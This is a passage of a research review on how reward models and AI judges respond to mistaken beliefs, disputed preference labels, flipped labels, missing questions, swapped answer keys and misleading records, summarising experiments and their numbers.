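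Shaheen and colleagues didn't train a reward learner on this feedback, but an example with their rewards shows what could go wrong. Suppose a route beside a hole is five steps shorter, and the reward is −1 for each step and −100 for falling in. Someone who believes that the elf has a one-in-three chance of slipping will sensibly choose the longer route. A learner that correctly models the ground as stable and uses β = 1 gives this choice a probability of 0.67 per cent (ignoring discounting), the same as the unexplained push. A learner that estimates β will disregard the choice if its model has no feature for distance from holes. If the model has that feature, the learner can wrongly infer that the person dislikes being near holes even when they are harmless. More feedback from people with the same belief would not correct either mistake.

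People's beliefs about the agent also affect their feedback. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed people a video of a simulated car either driving well or crashing, then asked them to compare faster and more cautious driving. Those who saw the crash favoured caution more (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group, the chance that the crash viewer is the more cautious of the two is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person is. The analysis covers only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video.

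Dandekar and colleagues also used a grid-world simulation to measure how much such beliefs can lower an agent's score. An agent that always moved as intended averaged 7.9 points when the simulated labellers knew this, and 1.7 when they assumed it moved at random 30 per cent of the time.

A robot's record can affect whether people correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed shapes in holes. They failed to correct 11.3 per cent of mistakes when the robot was usually wrong, but only 2.8 per cent when it was usually right. They needlessly corrected 2.0 per cent of good attempts when the robot was usually wrong, and 9.8 per cent when it was usually right.

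Some learners treat a lack of correction as approval. The weaker robot was heading for failure in 75 per cent of its attempts and the stronger one in 25 per cent. At these rates, about a quarter of the weaker robot's uncorrected attempts would be failures, compared with 1 per cent of the stronger one's. Wang and colleagues report 4 and 7 per cent for these shares, which are hard to reconcile with their other figures. Estimating β from pushes can't detect this problem, because the person doesn't push the robot in these attempts.

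### From three features to a language model

The finding about mistaken beliefs probably applies to language models too, because it concerns the people giving feedback, not the learner. A labeller who wrongly believes that a safe medicine is dangerous may prefer an answer that warns against it, and a reward model could learn to score such warnings highly. None of these studies tested this. Developers could try to model what labellers believe, or to change how labellers give feedback. The experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) take the second approach by training people to follow the assumed preference model.

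Bobu and colleagues' robot could detect its own gaps, but we have less reason to expect that a language reward model could. The robot had only 19 weightings, so it could check that none of them explained a demonstration. A large network can represent so many reward functions that it can nearly always find one that fits the feedback.

More flexible models interpret real corrections better. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people to infer where a robot should place an object. For one of the methods they compared, replacing a weighted sum of features with a small neural network cut the divergence between the inferred and true goals from 1.57 to 0.07. But a better fit also leaves less mismatch for the robot to detect if its model is still missing something.

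In an ordinary reward model, β has no separate meaning, because changing it only rescales the rewards. Bobu and colleagues had to fix the overall size of the weights before they could compare values of β, but Bradley-Terry training leaves the size of the rewards free and has no separate β. If the model can't find a pattern in the labels for some kind of answer, it learns a small difference in reward between those answers, just as it would if the labellers had no preference.

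A label also carries less information than a push. The robot can compare the direction and force of a push with the easiest way to get the same result, and extra effort suggests that the person wanted something else. A labeller who prefers an answer for a reason the reward model can't represent makes the same click as anyone else who prefers that answer, so the click doesn't reveal the reason.

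## Experiments on language reward models: contradicting labels and ignored questions

One label doesn't show why the labeller chose it, but when several people label the same pair, their labels show whether they agree. Reward models seldom receive this information. Few preference datasets keep each labeller's answers, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes, and developers usually merge the answers into a single majority label before training.

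Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labellers' judgements behind two well-known datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four labellers. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five labellers rated each answer from 1 to 5. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so a reward model trained on that version never received that feedback.

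### Why labellers disagree

Zhang and colleagues called a pair disputed if labellers disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them felt strongly. This was true of 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and noted likely causes, often more than one per pair. The most common cause was length, a factor in 38 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. For example, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and labellers chose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Formatting, unclear prompts and taste in creative writing were also common causes. Errors in the answers contributed to 14 per cent of the disputes in the MultiPref sample and 24 per cent in the HelpSteer2 sample.

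Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in what people want rather than labelling mistakes. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because the researchers inferred the causes without asking the labellers. Their ten categories describe prompts and answers, and none covers careless clicking. Two long answers nearly always differ in length or format, so someone looking for a reason why labellers disagreed will usually find one.

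*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labellers sometimes answer without having an opinion, and that researchers have no good way to tell when. Collecting a few votes per pair doesn't solve this problem. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studies hate speech labels, points out that a 2–1 split could mean that one of the three people misread the post.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest using the task to decide whether disagreement between labellers is error. If labellers count how often a name appears in a document, there is one right answer, so any disagreement is error. If they judge whether a sentence is sexist, they must draw on their own experience, so researchers should record the disagreement. Strict instructions can suppress it, but the results may then be useless. Kraus and Kroll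 retell the story of researchers who pressed for agreement on violence in television programmes and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### Decisive scores on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether reward models give two answers closer scores when people disagree about which is better. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, gave the two answers scores that differed by 1.57 on average when labellers agreed on the better one, and by 0.86 when most labellers called it a tie. When labellers had strong preferences in opposite directions, the average difference was 1.34, much closer to the average for agreement than to the average for ties.

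They also used small gaps in scores to guess which pairs were strongly disputed. They measured success as the chance that a random disputed pair has a smaller gap than a random agreed pair, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect predictor. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority verdicts got 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual label instead gave 0.44 and 0.49. Two large public reward models, tested only on MultiPref, got 0.49 and 0.40.

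Each test set contained only about 55 to 75 strongly disputed pairs, so scores between roughly 0.42 and 0.58 could be due to chance. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model's score of 0.40 is probably not due to chance. Its gaps tended to be larger on disputed pairs, so treating a *large* gap as a sign of dispute would have given a score of 0.60.

Majority verdicts lead to this because a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote produce the same label. It is more surprising that training on every label also fails, since a Bradley-Terry model can represent an even split by giving both answers the same reward. A plausible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the model is trained on only a few votes per pair and has to generalise from other pairs. If longer answers usually win, it learns to reward length and scores a very long answer far above a very short one, even though people's tastes in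 length are most likely to clash on such pairs.

An AI judge was no better at recognising disputes, though Zhang and colleagues' prompt allowed it to declare a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 74 per cent of disputed pairs, compared with 73 per cent of agreed pairs and 43 per cent of pairs that most labellers called ties. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57, 65 and 52 per cent, respectively.

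Such a judge can penalise a model for following a reasonable policy. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 50 prompts in a public benchmark, WildBench, on which they predicted the most disagreement. In 21 of them, some models complied with a request that others refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the response that complied. In six cases a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred the other response in five of them.

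Developers who only want to know which language model is best may never notice these problems. According to *Whose Gold?*, the two experts who labelled each MultiPref pair disagreed about half the time, but experts and crowdworkers still ranked the dataset's six models in the same order.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

As with the three-group panel, a gap of zero can hide strong preferences that cancel out. To tell such a split from real indifference, Zhang and colleagues trained a model that gives each answer a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between two answers then follows a normal distribution with

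mean = μ(A) − μ(B)

variance = σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρ × σ(A) × σ(B)

where ρ is higher when more labellers called the pair a tie. Differences between −0.5 and 0.5 count as ties, those from 0.5 to 1.5 as slight preferences, and larger ones as strong preferences. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares match the labellers' votes.

Suppose two answers have equal means and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92 per cent of labellers will call a tie. If both are 1, it predicts that only 28 per cent will, and 29 per cent will strongly prefer one answer or the other. A Bradley-Terry model would give a gap of zero in both cases.

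This model picked the better answer as often as the Bradley-Terry models did, about two times in three. It was better at recognising strongly disputed pairs, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A second model, which predicts how many labellers will give an answer each rating from 1 to 5, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2 but picked the better answer slightly less often. So the labellers' votes contain information about disputes that a single score doesn't include.

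The improvement is modest. At 0.65, the model wrongly ranks an agreed pair as more disputed than a disputed one about a third of the time. On MultiPref, its 0.62 is hardly better than the 0.60 available from reversing the ranking given by Nemotron's gaps, although nobody would have known in advance to reverse it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) goes further by letting the predicted distribution have several peaks, as it should if labellers split into opposing groups. On HelpSteer2, predictions with more than one peak became more frequent as the human ratings diverged.

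### What flipped labels change

Experimenters can also create contradictions on purpose. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of pairs from four public datasets, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that accuracy was unaffected until 30 to 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. With 30 per cent flipped, the models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their best accuracy.

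These percentages overstate how robust the models are, because random guessing is right half the time. A model that is right on 70 per cent of pairs would keep 71 per cent of its accuracy even if it were reduced to guessing. If it kept 93 per cent, its accuracy would fall to 65 per cent, and it would lose a quarter of its advantage over guessing. If it kept 79 per cent, as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did on one dataset, its accuracy would fall to 55 per cent.

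Still, most of the models ranked answers surprisingly well. As in the earlier label noise example, random flips shrink the gap between the answers' rewards but don't reverse it unless they affect more than half the labels. If 90 per cent of people prefer answer A and experimenters flip 30 per cent of the labels, A still wins 66 per cent of the recorded comparisons, and the reward gap that best fits the labels falls from 2.2 to about 0.7.

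The models' confidence shrank in the same way. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50 per cent. On one dataset, flipping 30 per cent of the labels reduced calibration error, the average mismatch between how confident a model is and how often it is right, from 0.183 to 0.086. The model had been overconfident, so the flips probably improved its calibration just by lowering its confidence, without making its judgements any better.

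Contradicting labels can therefore lower a model's confidence while barely changing its ranking. A developer who checks only accuracy would miss this, which is one reason to run calibration tests as well. But random flips affect every kind of pair equally, so the drop in confidence shows that something is wrong but not which kind of pair people object to. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that real disagreements often don't lower confidence even locally, since the models were about as confident on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. A more informative experiment would flip labels on a single topic and check whether confidence falls only there.

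### Correcting for a known share of errors

Some training methods deliberately discount labels that might be wrong. Most build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats an answer as having a high reward if training has made the model much more likely to produce it, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit these implied rewards to the comparisons. It therefore makes the same assumptions about labellers as an ordinary reward model.

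Robust DPO assumes that a known share ε of labels are flipped at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives its loss for each label as

((1 − ε) × loss for the label as given − ε × loss for the label reversed) / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.1, this is 1.125 times the ordinary loss minus 0.125 times the loss for the opposite label. Let a be the loss on the true preference and b the loss on its reverse. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, and the corrected loss is ((1 − ε)a − εb) / (1 − 2ε). With probability ε it is flipped, and the corrected loss is ((1 − ε)b − εa) / (1 − 2ε). Averaging the two losses with these probabilities cancels the b terms and leaves a. With enough data, training on the noisy labels is therefore equivalent to training on clean ones.

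If 82 of 100 labellers choose A and one label in ten is an accident, the correction recovers the true figure of 90 per cent who prefer A. If nobody made a mistake and 18 people really prefer B, the same correction lowers that number to 10. If only 10 people really prefer B, again without mistakes, the method estimates that everyone prefers A, and training keeps widening the gap between the two answers.

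### Discounting labels that the model doubts

Robust DPO treats all labels alike. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, instead estimate how likely each label is to be correct, using the model's own opinion. Suppose a labeller is reliable with probability η, and the model gives the labelled preference a probability of p. The label's weight is

w = p × η / (p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η))

Training then uses w instead of 1 as the target probability for the labelled preference. After each round, a labeller's reliability is set to the average weight of their labels. The published version makes these updates gradually, in small batches.

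The table shows what happens to one label from someone who is 90 per cent reliable. The push is how strongly the label moves the reward gap towards the labelled preference. It equals 1 − p in ordinary DPO and w − p in RE-PO.

| Model's probability for the labelled preference | Weight of the label | Push in ordinary DPO | Push in RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
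| 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

In ordinary DPO, a label has more influence the lower the probability the model assigns to it. In RE-PO, the label's influence rises at first as this probability falls, but then declines. When the model becomes more confident and the probability falls from 5 to 1 per cent, the label loses about three quarters of its influence, although the labeller is as reliable as before.

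Cao and colleagues write that a very low weight reverses the direction of training. The formula doesn't support this for labellers who are right more than half the time, because w is then always greater than p. The contradicting label still moves the model in the right direction, but very weakly.

Labels that contradict the model could therefore still correct it eventually if all labellers agree. Suppose every labeller disagrees with the model about one kind of pair, and the model can adjust its scores for that kind separately. If each round of training reached its target, the probability the model gives to the labellers' choice would rise from 1 per cent to 8, then 45, then 88. But real training takes small steps and usually makes only a few passes through the data, so labels that start with a fourteenth of their normal influence may never correct the model.

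A labeller who contradicts the model on one topic also loses influence on others. Suppose someone labels 100 pairs and the model confidently disagrees with 20 of those labels, all on one topic. If those 20 labels each get a weight of 0.08 and the rest get 0.99, the labeller's reliability falls from 0.90 to about 0.81. The next label to which the model assigns a probability of 1 per cent then gets a weight of about 0.04, half as much as before, even if it concerns another topic. RE-PO has only one reliability number per person, so it can't distinguish someone who clicks carelessly from someone who consistently disagrees about one topic.

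### Evidence that discounting helps

Some labels deserve very little weight because it's hard to see them as a minority taste that training should respect. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, the task was to classify a text about a South Korean film by giving a single number. Both answers gave the right number but added an explanation, which the instructions had ruled out. The answer labeled as better then continued with a long series of made-up exercises, some with wrong solutions. RE-PO gave this label a weight of 0.037. In another example, the answer labeled as better also continued with dozens of unrelated sentences, and RE-PO gave its label a weight of 0.011.

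RE-PO also improved the trained models. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers with a reference, it raised the length-corrected win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 28.5 to 35.5 per cent, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 40.8 to 44.1 per cent. On MultiPref, where 227 people supplied the labels, the gains were 3.0 and 4.4 percentage points, and a different AI judge found similar gains. Robust DPO did slightly worse than ordinary DPO on Mistral and clearly worse on Llama.

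These results are good evidence that discounting labels can improve answers by the judge's standards. They don't establish whether the discounting also removed valid objections, because the judge may share the majority's taste. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges pick winners about as readily when people disagree as when they agree. Cao and colleagues report that RE-PO assigned low reliability to a noticeable group of MultiPref labellers, whom they describe as noisy. They did not check separately whether these labellers were careless or just wanted different things.

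Cao and colleagues tested the reliability estimates on labels with known errors, and the estimates followed the true values closely. But the errors were random flips, as the method assumes. Their proof that the estimates converge on the true values also assumes that the model's predicted preferences are already correct. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high weights to wrong labels. They saw no sign of this in their experiments, all of which began with models that had already learned to follow instructions.

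Methods that estimate how noisy each pair is can fail when label errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to the length of the answers. Dr. DPO, which weights each pair by its estimated noise, did worse than ordinary DPO once 20 per cent or more of the labels were wrong. The paper's own method assumes nothing about the source of the errors and reduces the influence of pairs with large gaps. Its accuracy declined smoothly and stayed the highest.

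### When minority taste counts as noise

Whether discounting labels is harmless depends on what a method's designers count as an error. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) counts people's subjectivity as a source of noise, along with inconsistency and changes of mind. *PORT* (2026) describes a filter that scores each pair with an existing reward model and deletes pairs whose margin is too small. If the answer labelled as better must outscore the other by that margin, the filter removes the labels that contradict the reward model.

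Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, train image generators and explicitly divide unusual labels into mistakes and valid but uncommon tastes. As an example of taste, they asked 25 people to choose between two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat, and 18 preferred one while 7 preferred the other. Their method still puts both kinds of label in a single "minority" class and reduces the influence of that class.

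It does so by comparing each label with the predictions of several saved versions of the model. A label counts as suspect if their predictions tend to contradict it and vary in how strongly they do so. The paper calls these two quantities "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but both describe the model and use no information about the annotators.

Discounting such labels has a practical justification. When the researchers flipped 20 per cent of the labels at random, one model's quality score fell from 0.16 to 0.00, a loss of about half its gain from training on preferences. But they acknowledge that random flips differ from real minority tastes, which may be concentrated on particular kinds of picture. Ignoring the seven might be acceptable for an image generator that has to please most people, but it is a poor default for an overseer meant to detect errors in its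 own standards, because the people who have noticed an error may also be a minority.

### Taking away the question

A reward model can also miss a contradiction in the text it is scoring. A flawless solution to the wrong problem should get a low score, but the model can detect the mismatch only by comparing the solution with the question.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this on four reward models for mathematics. These models learn from solutions marked correct or incorrect and estimate the chance that a new solution is right. The researchers removed the question, replaced it with a different one, or put random numbers in it. In other tests they kept the question and deleted the first half of the working, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

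Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Deleting the second half of the working often changed them more, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. But the models did react when the question clashed with the solution. Pairing the solution with a different question changed the scores moderately, and changing the numbers in the question changed them more, especially on simple word problems.

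The researchers also used the reward models to choose the best of several solutions. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across four benchmarks. In the first column, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and in the second, a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model wrote eight. A different reward model chose the best solution in each case.

| What the reward model saw | Stronger solver | Weaker solver |
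|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one solution, no choice) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 67.4 | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 67.2 | 32.2 |
| Question and second half of the working | 66.4 | 32.2 |
| Question and first half of the working | 64.5 | 32.6 |
| Solution with a different question | 64.7 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the question plays only a small part. The stronger solver's results fit this conclusion well, because removing the question lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. For the weaker solver, the reward model raised accuracy by 10.4 points when given the full input, and removing the question reduced that gain by 3.0 points, as much as removing the first half of the working did.

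Removing a question is also different from contradicting it. A worked solution usually repeats the important numbers, so most of it can still be graded without the question. Substituting a different question is a fairer test of a blind spot, because a solution that was right for the original is now wrong. With the weaker solver, this substitution eliminated the whole benefit of choosing among solutions, so the reward model was clearly using the question, though not necessarily well. Xu and colleagues measured how far scores moved but not in which direction, so their results don't show how often a correct solution lost its high score when the numbers changed.

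No one seems to have repeated the full set of tests on the reward models of 2026. The closest work is *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), which covers general-purpose reward models, including six with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These models don't ignore the question. When the researchers attached an answer to four wrong prompts chosen at random, its score fell by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the model. Between 88 and 99 per cent of answers scored higher with their own prompt than with any of the four, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Even prompts on a related topic that asked for something else lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations.

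Reward models can still produce orderly scores without the question. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." Answers to the same original prompt still got similar scores. With the real prompts, a model's average score for each prompt correlated with people's average rating at 0.40 to 0.58. With the fixed instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. A developer who looked only at the pattern of scores might not notice that the question was missing.

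The kind of label used in training may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models of their own. When a model learned to predict only whether people had chosen or rejected an answer, as a one or a zero, a wrong prompt lowered its scores by only 0.7 standard deviations. When it learned from comparisons that accounted for how far apart the ratings were, the drop was 2.3. With a model nearly three times as large, the drops were 2.0 and 2.6. Xu and colleagues' mathematics models also learned from yes-or-no labels, so their training may have done less to make their scores depend on the question. Other researchers have tried training methods that directly tie scores to the prompt.

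## Experiments on AI judges: evidence that is shown and overruled

Some reward models barely use the question when they score an answer. An AI judge takes its instructions and evidence as text, so experimenters can test it more directly. They can put a statement in the prompt that contradicts what the judge learned in training, and see which of the two determines the verdict.

### Changing the answer key

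Lee and colleagues ran this test on thirteen judges and four datasets of quiz questions. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to mark the candidate correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference. The researchers then swapped the reference for a false one. In a *random swap*, the false reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, the reference answer for the number of University of California campuses changed from 10 to 126.

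They also wrote a candidate answer to match each reference, which gives four pairings per question:

| | Candidate says 10 | Candidate says 126 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference says 10 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Reference says 126 | Incorrect | Correct |

The main measure is the accuracy gap:

gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A judge that always followed the reference would get all four pairings right, for a gap of zero. A judge that ignored the reference and marked from its own knowledge would get both pairings right with the original reference and both wrong with the swapped one, for a gap of 100 points. A judge that combined the reference with its own knowledge might accept a candidate only if it matches the reference and is true, or accept any candidate that meets either condition. Either rule would get one of the two swapped pairings wrong, for a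 gap of 50 points.

The results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions, include judges close to several of these patterns. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted the answer matching the swapped reference | Rejected the original answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
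| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

GPT-4o usually accepted an answer only if it matched the reference and was true. The small Qwen model usually accepted an answer that met either condition. Llama often made both mistakes, and scored lower than it would have by rejecting every answer.

These differences would matter if the reference recorded a recent event that the judge had not learned about. GPT-4o would tend to mark down a system that gave the new answer, while the Qwen judge would tend to pass a system that still gave the old one.

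### Disagreement and confidence

The gap was smaller when the false reference was more believable. GPT-5 wrote the false references for these *plausible swaps*, and the researchers kept only those that all thirteen judges considered wrong. On SciQ, GPT-4o's gap fell from 48.7 to 22.0 points and Llama-3.3-70B's from 59.8 to 13.2.

Gaps were also larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. A judge's training data may include enough about Dwayne Johnson to make it confident that he didn't play the Elephant Man, but too little about an obscure person to make it as confident. Gaps were smaller on questions whose answers change quickly than on questions about lasting facts.

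In the control described earlier, where the new reference was the judge's own answer, the gap nearly vanished on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions. This rules out a general difficulty with altered references. It also suggests that disagreement alone isn't enough to make a judge overrule a reference, because the original references here contradicted the judges' answers, and the judges followed them about as well as the ones they agreed with. In many of these cases the judge may have been unsure, or both answers may have been defensible. For example, one original reference was "separationism", and GPT-4o had answered "secularism". Together with the results on famous people and lasting facts, this suggests that judges mostly overrule a reference when they are confident that it is wrong.

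### Better prompts and better judges

Lee and colleagues tried four prompt changes with GPT-4o. The table gives the accuracy gap, in points, on SciQ and on PopQA, which is mostly "who" questions.

| Prompt | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | PopQA, random swap | PopQA, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
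| Worked examples of swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reason before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reason several times and take a vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

None of these closed the gap everywhere. An explicit instruction to use only the reference reduced the gap for random swaps by 30 to 40 per cent on each of the four datasets. Written reasoning nearly eliminated the gap for plausible swaps on PopQA, but increased it for random swaps on SciQ.

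To see why reasoning could hurt, the researchers read 50 cases in which it had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In all of them, GPT-4o appealed to its own knowledge. In one case, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that this was incorrect and that the enemy should be Shere Khan. It then rejected the answer that matched the reference.

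Lee and colleagues also argue that more capable judges don't do better. Their evidence is strongest for models that don't reason at length before answering. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the gap for random swaps on SciQ rose from 42 points at 7 billion parameters to 49 at 32 billion and 58 at 72 billion. Larger models have probably learned more science, which gives them more grounds to overrule a false reference.

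The claim that capability doesn't help fits the older judges in these data better than it fits GPT-5, whose gap for random swaps was at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Size also helped the Qwen-3 models that were trained to reason. Their gap on SciQ fell from 40 points with 4 billion parameters to 14 with 30 billion, while the ordinary 30-billion version had a gap of 49. Asking GPT-4o to reason didn't have the same effect on SciQ, which suggests that training a model to reason matters more than having it write out its steps.

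### Ruling for one side of mixed evidence

Judges newer than GPT-5 still have trouble with a different kind of contradiction, in which the evidence in the prompt points both ways. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges real-world claims with evidence that human annotators had collected. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient. A *cherry-pick override* is a verdict of "supports" or "refutes" on a claim that the benchmark labels as conflicting.

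One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people, but qualified this for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three judges returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

The prompt encouraged the judges to use the "conflicting" label by listing four situations that called for it, giving three worked examples and telling them not to reduce mixed evidence to "refutes". Four individual judges still ruled for one side on between 21 and 48 per cent of the 150 conflicting claims.

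In a follow-up experiment, each judge listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave its verdict with the list in front of it. The last column below shows how many one-sided verdicts went against evidence in the judge's own list.

| Judge | One-sided verdicts, detailed prompt | One-sided verdicts, labels only briefly explained | One-sided verdicts after listing the evidence | Judge had listed opposing evidence |
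|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 18% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 22% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 39% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 25% | 13 of 37 |

When a judge ruled against evidence it had listed, there were typically two such items. Xu also asked the judges in a separate conversation whether the evidence contained both real support and real refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had ruled for one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. When they had correctly ruled for one side, they answered yes only 8 and 12 per cent of the time, respectively. The test was unreliable for the other two judges, which often failed to find both sides even in claims they had labelled as conflicting.

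These two judges could often find the opposing evidence, so failing to notice it can't explain most of their one-sided verdicts. But a judge can list a point and reasonably decide that it is too minor to change the verdict. Someone could defend "refutes" for the claim about masks on those grounds.

Xu reports the rates as disagreements with the benchmark rather than as mistakes, because the benchmark's labels are hard to confirm. Two people reviewed 20 claims for Xu using the same written rules. One marked three claims as conflicting and the other marked two, but they did not mark any of the same claims.

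The judges also ruled for one side between 9 and 29 per cent of the time on 35 claims labelled as having insufficient evidence. A general tendency to pick a side could explain part of both this result and the one on conflicting evidence.

A panel of judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. The three-judge panel of older models ruled for one side on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims. In 13 of the 27 verdicts Xu examined, one judge had declined to take a side and the other two had outvoted it. The panel's confidence was little help in finding the errors, because it averaged 0.90 for one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims and 0.93 for correct verdicts on clear ones.

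Changes to the prompt worked better here than in the experiments with swapped references. The detailed prompt led to far fewer one-sided verdicts than a prompt that only briefly explained the labels, but to more false reports of conflict on clear claims. Listing the evidence first helped three of the four judges. One of the three, GPT-5.6 Terra, made 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on the 150 conflicting claims, but it also wrongly reported a conflict on 11 more of the 100 clear ones.

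### Trusting a document too much

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and defer to a document they should have questioned. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) collects several examples from other researchers. Judges shown earlier scores for an answer move towards those scores, even when told to disregard them. Models that audit code miss more flaws after a false assurance from another tool, and AI agents often adopt corrupted results from their tools.

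Their own experiment used internet technical standards. A judge had to decide whether an answer's citation of an old standard was still valid. It saw the answer, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the old standard and the newer one that had replaced it. In some versions the judge also saw an official-looking record that listed the old standard as in force, because the researchers had deleted the replacement from it.

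The table shows how many of the same 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| What the judge saw besides the two texts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Record: "in force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Record: "no replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| "In force", labelled as an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

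Every judge caught fewer outdated citations with the incomplete record than without it, and the same happened when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half of the replacements. "No replacement recorded" was true, but the judges still missed many outdated citations they could catch from the texts alone.

A warning restored most of the lost catches for three of the four judges, but it also brought back false alarms. Shah and colleagues included 48 valid citations of standards that a newer document had updated without replacing. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of these when it had only the texts, to none when it had the record, and to 8 when it had both the record and the warning. For Gemini the numbers were 6, 0 and 6. The warning seems to have led the judges to rely on the texts instead of the record, without making them better at weighing the two.

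In some of the silent approvals, the judge could report the conflict when given a way to do so. When the researchers added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of possible findings, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations. The other judges chose it three times at most. Developers who don't give a judge a way to report a contradiction may therefore wrongly conclude that it can't detect one, though the missing option was not the main problem for most of these judges.

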